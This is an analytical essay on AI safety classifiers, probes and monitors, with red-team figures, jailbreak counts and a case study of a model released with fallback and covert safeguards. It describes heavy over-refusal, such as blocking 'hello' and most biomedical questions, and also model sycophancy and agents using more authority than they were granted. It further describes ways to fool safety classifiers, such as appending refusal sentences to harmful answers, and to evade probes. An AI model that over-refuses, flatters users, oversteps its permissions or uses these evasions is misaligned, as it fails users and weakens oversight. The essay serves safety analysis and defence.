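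The refusal figure is also uncertain. Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where 0.38% is 19 conversations. Some users are also affected more than the average suggests, because the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If chemistry made up 1% of harmless traffic and accounted for all the blocks, an overall f of 0.2% would mean blocking one chemistry question in five.

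*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation. Its central change is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with its prompt. Because this classifier used a lot of compute, the team put a lighter one in front of it, an arrangement that GPT-6 Astra also uses. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the patterns inside the main model. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system used a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block.

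With two stages, a false positive at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, since the second stage can still let the answer through. A harmful answer that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the probe sends on 95% of the model's harmful answers and the external check stops 90% of those, c is 85.5%.

| System | Computation, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
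|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of testing the final system. For a month from December 2025, the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in "shadow" mode, classifying exchanges without blocking them, and flagged 0.05%. Adding that to the invented model's 0.2% gives 0.25%, comfortably within the limit. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

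The reduction in compute is the clearest gain. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two before it. The evidence for greater robustness is also thin. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards changed along the way. A developer couldn't use these counts to check a floor on harmful answers, because c can't be calculated from them.

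### What a classifier can know that the model doesn't

A second system with the same information and training as the model would tend to make the same mistakes. A high c therefore requires some advantage over the model, and the most direct one is seeing the model's answer. A filter that reads only the prompt has to predict how the model will respond. It will block some harmful prompts that the model would have refused anyway, and it will needlessly turn away some users whose prompts look alarming but would have been handled safely.

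Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, tested this idea on models that accept both text and images. They retrained an existing filter, LoD, to predict whether the answer would be harmful instead of whether the prompt was. On the model LLaVA 1.6, the share of harmless responses it blocked fell from 63% to 11%, but the share of harmful ones it let through rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. Their own classifier, OutGuard, reads the model's internal states while the model produces the answer. On LLaVA 1.6, it blocked 7.5% of harmless responses and let through 5.5% of harmful ones, both lower than the retrained filter. On a second model, Qwen 3.5, OutGuard blocked about half as many harmless responses as the retrained filter but let through 1.2% of harmful ones, compared with the filter's 0.3%.

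Those figures make classifiers that look at answers seem better than they are, because they count blocking a response that was already a refusal as an error, even though the user loses little when that happens. On harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, the over-refusal rate with OutGuard was still 58% for LLaVA and 63% for Qwen. Every rival did as badly or worse, but no floor in this report's examples would allow rates that high.

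Giving the classifier the rest of the conversation helps for a similar reason. An answer that looks harmless by itself may look harmful when read with the prompt that produced it, which is why Cunningham and colleagues moved to exchange classifiers.

An account's history over many requests provides a further signal. Suppose an attacker sends the invented system 100 harmful requests. If each has a 0.75% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about a 53% chance that at least one works, so a floor on single requests doesn't protect against persistent attackers. But the attacker will set off the classifier about four times on average, while a harmless user with 100 requests will do so 0.2 times. Investigating accounts after three blocks would catch about 80% of such attackers and flag 0.1% of harmless users. With one attacker per 1,000 users, roughly two in five of the investigated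 accounts would belong to attackers, compared with one in fifty of the individual blocks. In practice, false positives cluster, and a toxicologist could reach three blocks in a morning, so the rule is better suited to starting a review than to closing accounts.

Finally, a developer can update a classifier without retraining the model. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week, without changing the classifiers. The system held for five days. By the end, the 339 participants who had passed at least one level had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the attacks, and four of them had passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says that in a real deployment it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, investigated them, and updated the classifiers once it found a weakness. That would help only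 if the company found the weakness before somebody made serious use of it, and the demonstration did not test how quickly it could.

### Errors that the model and the classifier share

Engineers call the use of several imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares it with nuclear safety, where operators rely on monitoring and emergency plans as well as a dependable plant. Extra layers add little protection if the same cases defeat all of them, and classifiers have at least one tendency that makes this likely.

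*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some classifiers wrongly judge an answer safe because it is worded like a refusal. The likely cause is their training data, which often takes safe answers from safety-trained models, which refuse in stock phrases, and harmful answers from models without that training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". A classifier can therefore score well on this data by learning to treat apologies as safe.

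To measure the effect, Feng and colleagues added a sentence of refusal to harmful answers, which otherwise stayed the same and remained harmful. They counted how many answers each of nine classifiers had caught before but now passed as safe. For WildGuard, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict on 37.7% of the harmful answers, while unrelated sentences did so on 0.7%. WildGuard had originally caught 67% of the answers, but would have caught only about 30% if every one had contained the most damaging sentence. GuardReasoner-8B would have caught 16%, and Qwen3Guard-8B 6%. For two classifiers whose training data included more varied safe answers, refusal sentences changed the verdict about as rarely as unrelated sentences did.

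The weakness matters for c because a safety-trained model can apologise and then help anyway, and the apology makes the classifier less likely to catch the mistake. The researchers inserted the sentences themselves, so how often this happens is unknown. They partly fixed the weakness by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of a classifier's internal components, which cut the average failure rate across seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy. For the two GuardReasoner classifiers, the rate was still 8.5% and 11.7%.

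Other shared errors occur because some requests are harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked each separately. Among pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, a Llama Guard classifier, differences in how readily the unguarded model complied with each request accounted for 71% of the correlation between failures. A developer can't remove that part of the correlation by choosing a classifier with a different design, and instead needs one that performs well on the hard requests.

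Five of the seven safeguards also made no measurable difference to successful attacks. The Llama Guard classifier reduced them from 74% to 3%, and another safeguard reduced them to 65%. Llama Guard let through 19% of a second type of attack, so c depends on the combination of model, classifier and attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared the complete stack with an estimate built from tests of its separate parts. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, the estimate was too low for successful attacks. It was also too low for harmless requests refused, at 60% compared with an actual 83%. A safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives, and separate tests can't capture that. The formulas at the start of this section can show whether a classifier might let both floors be met, but the developer still has to test the assembled system against both.

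Developers can choose which classifiers to combine. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. The probe and one classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did, while using less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also added probes to production versions of Gemini. In Yang's tests, using a different company's model as the second judge helped much less. A DeepSeek judge shared nearly as many errors with the Claude judges as the Claude judges shared with each other.

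Counting referrals to a human as catches can also inflate c. One of Yang's judges often referred an action instead of deciding. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. The 1.4% figure is valid only if somebody reviews those referrals before the action goes ahead.

### Training the model to suit its filter

The developer can also train the model to produce answers that its classifier judges correctly, rather than look for a classifier to match a fixed model. The obvious method is to penalise the model whenever the classifier blocks it. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this pushes answers to just below the cutoff, where the classifier is least reliable, so both false positives and false negatives rise.

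Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the cutoff on either side. If t is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that an answer is unsafe, and u measures how useful the answer is, the reward is

u + |t − 0.5|.

An answer with t = 0.05 or t = 0.95 earns 0.45 from the second term, while one with t = 0.45 earns 0.05. A short proof supports the idea. It assumes that showing an answer becomes less valuable as t rises, that blocking it becomes more valuable, and that the cutoff is where the two values are equal. Under these assumptions, the system does worst at the cutoff and never gets worse as answers move away from it.

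Ball and Haupt trained four models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, used Llama Guard 2 as the filter, and had GPT-4.1 grade the whole system's output. Harmfulness fell for all four. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average harm score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness hardly changed, at 2.75 against 2.72 on a scale of 1 to 4. The largest model lost 0.05 points of helpfulness, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer with conflicting floors would want this result, since harmfulness falls without a clear loss of helpfulness.

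However, meeting both floors depends on a competent classifier. When the researchers replaced Llama Guard with the smaller ShieldGemma-2B in a version of the method without the usefulness term, harm fell again, from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. With Llama Guard, the same version made the smallest model refuse almost everything. In both cases, training reduced harm by making the model less helpful, so it failed the helpfulness floor instead of the safety floor.

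The method can also create shared errors. If the classifier is confidently wrong about some type of harm, the reward encourages the model to produce more of it, as Ball and Haupt acknowledge. They did not test what happens when the developer later replaces the classifier, although quick replacement is one of the main reasons to have a separate classifier. The method also rewards a blatantly unsafe answer as much as a clearly safe one, so the model's own score can worsen while the system's improves. In one variant, the researchers rewarded the model for answering unsafe prompts more unsafely, so that the filter would catch the answers more easily. The filter failed to catch enough of them, and the harm score of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.14 to 0.27. A developer that uses such training should also test the model without its filter, especially if some customers can use it that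 way.

### What no outside filter can guarantee

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a filter cannot make every model safe, however good it is.

Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to open, so the model has time to open one but the filter doesn't. The argument depends on this difference in speed, which arises because developers want filters that use much less computation than the model they guard.

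A second theorem covers filters that read answers. For any model, there is another model of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies where harm is hard to recognise from the text. An output filter is easy to build if anyone can see that an answer is harmful.

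Both theorems prove that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT-6 is one of them. Ball and colleagues describe the models in their main proof as contrived. They defend the result by pointing to the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that at first looked artificial later led to real thefts. A floor is a weaker requirement than the guarantee that the theorems rule out. A developer can still show that a particular system answers fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a particular test, but it can't prove from outside the model that the same c will hold for prompts designed to defeat the filter.

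The theorems also assume that the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings. This assumption only partly applies to a probe, which uses the results of the model's computation without repeating it. Whether this is enough to catch deliberately hidden requests is still an empirical question, and the best evidence so far is the one serious vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts.

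## Which floors cannot be moved off the model?

A developer can move a floor off the model only if something outside the model can recognise a violation and correct it. Classifiers can do both for weapons instructions, because the danger is in the text and blocking the text removes it. Floors on over-refusal or flattery fail at least one of these conditions. How much of safety belongs in the model has been disputed since 2024.

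### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that safety is not a property of the model, with a few exceptions. The best example in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, is the phishing email. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it would have to refuse to write any emails in order to refuse phishing emails.

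Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A developer gains nothing by moving the floor from the model to a classifier, because the classifier gets the same innocent email and has no more information about the link. An account's history is more useful here too, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst investigating afterwards may also have the attack itself as evidence.

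Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agreed with much of the essay but argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Dangerous knowledge is probably the best example of a floor that cannot be moved off the model. Anthropic notes in its work on dual-use knowledge that safeguards outside the model don't change what it knows, and that a determined attacker may get past them. The company has experimented with filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, which works even if someone runs the model without those safeguards. But filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a vetted biosecurity lab that needs advanced virology would need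 a separately trained one. Anthropic later showed that training can confine such knowledge to a removable part of the model, which could avoid the second training run.

Companies have moved much of the biology floor off the model. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to say their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. By 2025 they said that their best models might have them and that classifiers would block harmful answers.

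Narayanan and Kapoor now want defences spread even more widely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they recommend measures such as better screening of synthetic biology orders. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes their wider position in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that controlling an AI system is not enough if its own aims are bad.

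Much of the disagreement depends on who causes the harm. The phishing argument requires a malicious user who hides the purpose of a request, and the 2024 essay is explicitly about misuse. But a model that flatters or deceives can harm a user who hides nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such harms in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that some harmful effects of sycophancy surprised most observers. Their argument for moving misuse floors off the model is strong, but it doesn't apply to floors on how the model treats an honest user.

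### What a filter can do to an answer

A filter can let an answer through, remove it or replace it, and removal is enough to enforce a ban on recognisable content. Narayanan and Kapoor allow only exceptions of this type. These are child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, which are objectionable whatever the recipient does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but they dropped the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject consented. A developer can still ban all nude images, which a filter can recognise, because this would inconvenience honest users far less than a ban on all emails.

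Such a floor can be moved off the model, but the system may still fail to meet it. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested worked well on weapons questions. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini deal with cyberattacks, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to separate. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new research, reports that existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method in the DeepMind study. None of those methods would therefore meet a 99% floor on those attacks.

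Blocking can't undo a refusal, so a safeguard that only blocks can't take over a floor on answering harmless requests. If the system instead passes refused requests to a second, more willing model, the floor moves to that model, because the user gets help only if the developer has trained it to give that help.

A filter can still help indirectly, by letting the developer train the model to be more permissive. Candidate A from the first example answers 0.4% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Suppose the available classifier stops 80% of the model's harmful answers and blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests the model would have answered.

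| System | Harmful requests answered (at most 1%) | Harmless requests refused (at most 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A alone | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Candidate A with the classifier | about 0.1% | about 5.5% |
| Permissively retrained model alone | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Permissively retrained model with the classifier | 0.8% | about 1.0% |

Adding the classifier to Candidate A makes over-refusal slightly worse. Only the last system meets both floors, and its improvement in helpfulness comes entirely from retraining. But without the classifier, the retrained model answers ten times as many harmful requests as Candidate A did. The developer has moved the harm floor from the model to the classifier so that the model can meet the helpfulness floor, and must keep the classifier running wherever people can reach the model.

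### Flattery

Flattery is harder to filter because a flattering answer may be wrong only in comparison with what the model would have told someone else. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) tells annotators to count a reply as sycophantic only if the user gave some cue, the reply went along with it, and this made the reply less accurate or otherwise less sound. If annotators can't tell whether there was a cue, they must mark the case "indeterminate", whatever the reply looks like. A filter that reads only replies can't tell whether there was a cue, so under these rules it would have to mark every case "indeterminate".

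Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested how much such a filter could detect anyway. They chose 600 everyday topics on which either view is defensible, and asked 17 models 30 times whether each topic was good or bad. If a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, they counted that as its normal view. Then, in new conversations, the user stated the opposite preference but gave no new information. A reply that switched to the user's side counted as sycophantic. The models switched in 5% to 56% of replies, and more capable models generally switched less.

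The detectors had only the replies as input. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sycophantic reply higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one; guessing gives 50%. The best detector averaged 70.1%, and on GPT-5.6-luna every detector was close to guessing. Two general-purpose language models, asked to judge the replies without special training, averaged 59% and 54%.

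Training on replies from several models worked better. A detector trained on nine open models reached an AUROC of 79.5% on GPT models it had never seen, so the text contains some evidence of flattery, but far too little for a floor. If the scores for sound and sycophantic replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would have to flag about 37% of the sound replies to catch 80% of the sycophantic ones. If it could flag only 0.3% of sound replies, the allowance in the earlier classifier example, it would catch about 6% of the sycophantic ones.

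The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because Jiang and colleagues told the models not to mention the user or the user's preference, which removed obvious signs such as praise for the user's choice. Some real flattery is much easier to spot. According to the newsletter jasmi.news, during the GPT-4o episode of April 2025 users tested the model with messages about going off their medication and believing they were Jesus Christ, and it kept replying cheerfully. A classifier given both sides of that exchange could have caught the flattery.

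A more ambitious safeguard could copy the researchers' labelling method. It would ask the model a neutral version of the user's question, compare the two answers, and send the neutral one if they differed. This would at least double the computation for every question it checked. It would also have to distinguish a stated preference from relevant information, because an answer about eating peanuts should change when the user mentions an allergy. The neutral answer must also be sound, so the developer would still need a floor on the model's own judgement.

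Detectors that read the model's internal states do better. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 88% to 100% on four datasets. *MONICA* (2025) monitors for sycophancy while a model is still reasoning, with over 80% accuracy in the middle and later layers of the network. These results are on prepared examples, and even 98% accuracy could mean more false positives than a strict floor allows. Such detectors also require access to the model's internals, which most companies that build on another company's API don't have. When *MONICA* detects sycophancy, it also adjusts the internal states. This happens at the system level, but it changes how the model reasons and behaves rather than filtering its answers.

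### Honesty and long conversations

A filter outside the model can easily check some statements, for example by comparing a quoted law with a database or redoing a calculation. Checking what a model says about its own reasons or actions is much harder, especially if the only record is the text the model produced. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone couldn't reveal.

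Internal probes might help here too, but the evidence is mixed. On Llama-3.3-70B, simple probes separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the deception was also visible in the text, and the probes sometimes reacted to scenarios that were merely about deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists several tasks on which probes matched or beat text-only monitors, and another in which access to the internals gave an AI auditor no advantage. Its own probes worked well on models with a hidden goal, where an earlier study's probes had failed. A developer could reasonably use a probe as an additional check on honesty, but these results don't justify accepting a dishonest model because a probe monitors it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their production systems to counter misuse, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that neither system addresses the possibility that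 further training teaches a model to evade its probes.

Safeguards are measurably weak in long conversations, and they can also act too late. Suppose a user spends three weeks discussing a business plan, and the model is slightly too encouraging in each of 200 replies. No single reply would justify a block. By the time the pattern is clear, the user may have quit their job, and blocking the next reply would not undo the effect of the earlier ones. A monitor that reads the whole history could warn the user, alert a reviewer or end the conversation, but it can't supply the mild doubts that a better model would have raised in the first week.

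OpenAI's commitment, after the GPT-4o episode, to block launches over sycophancy fits this analysis, because it puts the floor on the model.

### Limits on what an agent may do

By contrast, some floors for AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending messages or deleting records, may never have belonged on the model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues this by distinguishing harmful content from harmful actions. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a model or filter can learn to recognise it from examples. But a command to delete user 7731 may be routine maintenance or a disaster, depending on what the agent's user authorised.

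In their notation, A is the authority the user granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses. The action stays within its limits when

auth(a) ⊆ A,

meaning that everything it uses is part of what the user granted. Since the text the model reads often leaves out A, training the model on that text can't teach it where the limit is. Nor can a test that records only whether the model refused or complied. An agent that tidies one folder using access to that folder gets the same score as one that uses access to the entire account.

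Li and Zhao instead require an action to pass three tests, each of which works as a floor. The action must accomplish what the user wanted, stay within the granted authority, and not follow instructions that an attacker planted in something the agent read. To enforce the limit on authority, they propose a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor keeps a record of the granted authority, compares each proposed action with it, and then permits the action, narrows it, or refers it to a person.

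The evidence comes from three earlier studies. In one, training models to resist planted instructions taught them to react to surface features, and a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. In another, agents with such training failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for agents without it. The trained models were also easier to fool with attacks that avoided the expected words. When retrieved text included a request to delete an account as a "QA" demonstration, the model without this training refused, while the trained one carried out attacks of this kind 78% of the time.

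Even without attackers or defensive training, models in the remaining study used the least authority necessary from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. Li and Zhao attribute this partly to the design of the tools. A tool with access to everything is easier to use because it may require no details, while a tool limited to one folder requires the agent to specify the folder.

These results are good evidence that current training doesn't keep agents within their authority, but they don't show that training can't. The account-deletion example suggests it can, because the model refused before its defensive training, so its weights must have contained some relevant judgement that the training damaged. A developer could also put A in the text, by writing in the system prompt that the agent may read invoices but not pay them, and train the model to obey such limits. Li and Zhao mention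 one defence that labels untrusted input for the model and performs worse than no defence, but that label marks where an instruction came from, not what the user authorised.

As presented, none of the three studies compares a monitor with a well-trained model on the same tasks. The case for the monitor rests mainly on its design. If A is a written list of permissions, software can check every action against it and clever wording won't change the result, which even a model that usually respects the list can't guarantee.

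Writing the list is difficult, and Li and Zhao acknowledge it as an open problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to "sort out my inbox". The monitor can allow the agent to archive messages and forbid it to delete them or write to strangers. But if the agent archives an unread letter from the tax office, it has harmed the user while staying within its permissions. The user could require approval for every action, but would then be doing much of the work. If another AI model decides what the user probably meant to authorise, the system again depends on a model's judgement. Li and Zhao's suggestion that external enforcement is an argument for removing model-level defences therefore goes too far, because the monitor can enforce a hard limit on permissions but the model still chooses among the permitted actions.

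### Which floors can move

| Floor | Can it move off the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding recognisable harmful content | Yes | The harm is visible in the answer, and a filter can remove it. |
| Withholding dual-use help from malicious users | Yes, but to identity checks and account review | A filter that reads only the text has the same missing information as the model. |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge | No | A filter can hide the knowledge, but it remains available to anyone who gets past the filter. |
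| Answering harmless requests | No | A filter can't supply a missing answer. It can only make more permissive training acceptable. |
| Stating checkable facts correctly | Partly | Outside sources can expose an error, but a correct answer still has to come from somewhere. |
| Being honest about its own reasons and actions | Not on current evidence | The text may not reveal the lie, and results from internal probes are mixed. |
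| Not flattering the user | Mostly no | Only blatant cases are visible in one exchange. The rest require a comparison with the model's unprompted view. |
| Showing good judgement over a long conversation | Mostly no | A monitor can interrupt or refer the conversation, but can't replace the advice the model should have given earlier. |
| Staying within granted permissions | Yes, if someone has written them down | Software can compare each action with the list before it happens. |
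| Choosing well among permitted actions | No | The monitor allows all of them. |

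## What happened when one model was released with two sets of limits?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of model weights as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The release combined the two approaches, using safeguards where the model wasn't enough on its own and giving different users different safeguards.

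The conflict began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class. The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. This protected the public from attackers but also kept the model from people who wanted it for finance or ordinary programming.

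Biology raised a similar problem. Gene therapists need to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and someone designing a dangerous virus might need to as well. Anthropic tested its models on this task, using a type of virus that delivers gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained them for it.

Anthropic decided to launch the model with very broad safeguards and narrow them afterwards. The company estimates in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

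### Falling back to a weaker model

At launch, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable model. According to the Anthropic system card, the API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. An older set of classifiers still refuses a narrow group of weapons questions outright.

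Fallback sends a flagged request to a weaker model. If the flag was a false positive, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. If the flag was correct, the weaker model receives a harmful request, so the safety floor depends on what that model will do and is able to do. A suitable fallback model is therefore weak in the dangerous subject and good at everything else.

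Suitable fallback models become harder to find as the whole range improves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version current in November 2026, lists Opus 5.5 among the company's models. Yet most apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, probably because Opus 5.5 is itself too capable. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7%. If the fallback models stay the same while Fable improves, users whose requests are wrongly flagged will get answers from models that are further behind Fable.

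The evidence that the classifiers controlled cyber misuse at launch was fairly good. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it with flagged requests blocked, though these tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

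The system card describes a biology risk that no classifier can reduce. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biology capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model.

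### The safety margin

Anthropic set its classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin" and gives two reasons for it. A classifier that flags doubtful cases misses fewer harmful ones, and the margin protects against small jailbreaks.

Suppose a classifier rates each request from 0 to 100, and requests become dual-use at 60. The developer sets the cutoff at 40, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points. An attacker then finds a wording that lowers any score by 15. A dual-use request that scored 62 now scores 47, and the system still flags it. A request that scored 50 now scores 35 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. With a cutoff of 60, the same wording would have let the dual-use request through. A wording that lowered scores by 30 would get that request past either cutoff.

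The drawback of this margin is that every honest request scoring between 40 and 60 goes to the weaker model, even though nobody considers those requests dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Many honest biology requests fall inside it because schoolwork, medicine and weapons research share a vocabulary. At launch, the company sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model.

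### Fewer than 5% of sessions

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. Both statements can be true, as a hypothetical breakdown shows.

| Users | Share of all sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 3% | 90% | 2.70% |
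| Cybersecurity | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| Everyone else | 96% | 0.5% | 0.48% |
| All | 100% | | 4.08% |

In this example, 4% of sessions account for 88% of the fallbacks. If w_g is group g's share of sessions and f_g is its fallback rate, the average is

F = Σ w_g × f_g.

A group with a 3% share can add at most three percentage points to F, even if every one of its sessions triggers a fallback. So a 5% cap on the average can't by itself protect any group that makes up less than 5% of sessions. To protect biologists, a developer needs a separate cap on f_g for biologists.

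*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven the burden was. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston entered 500 questions from a collection of ordinary health searches into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12. The system sent 243 of them, or 48.6%, to the weaker model.

The fallback rate was 88.9% for questions about cancer and 79.3% for reproductive health, but zero for questions about treatment. It was 95% for questions containing the word "survive". Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that the classifier was responding to disease vocabulary and the way the questions were framed, since nothing about the questions suggested unsafe intent.

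The 48.6% is not a good estimate for health questions in general, because the team took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which favours questions that open with words such as "are" and "can", and asked each only once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 90% of the questions that had triggered a fallback, which suggests they were harmless, although a much weaker model also has less harmful information to reveal. Someone who asked about surviving cancer still got an answer from Opus 4.8, and that answer may have been nearly as good as the one it replaced.

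Scientists probably lost more. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran the model on eight sets of biomedical questions and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions, depending on the set. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 showed no such pattern. On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 matched or beat every other model in the study. This comparison may overstate its ability, because a refusal rate of 99.4% leaves only six questions in a thousand to score, and those may be unusually easy. But the results show clearly enough that the classifiers, rather than the model's ability, were the main limit on biomedical users.

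Individual complaints were similar. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. It also quotes a customer whose session triggered the safeguards after they had typed only "hello!". Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

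A test of the model alone would not show any of this. The system card reports that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts about subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. The model would have answered, but the classifiers intervened first.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests about building frontier AI models. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the system would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests by methods such as changing the prompt or altering the model's internal activity. It would not notify the user or pass the requests to another model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

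Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it had kept the safeguards hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and ship sooner, with very few false positives.

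That argument covers only how many users a safeguard catches by mistake, not what happens to them. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, use another company's model or complain, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it. The hidden safeguard would also distort the measurements that floors depend on, because a standard over-refusal test would not count a deliberately poor answer as a refusal. A developer could then meet its floor for answering harmless requests while giving poor answers to the people who sent them.

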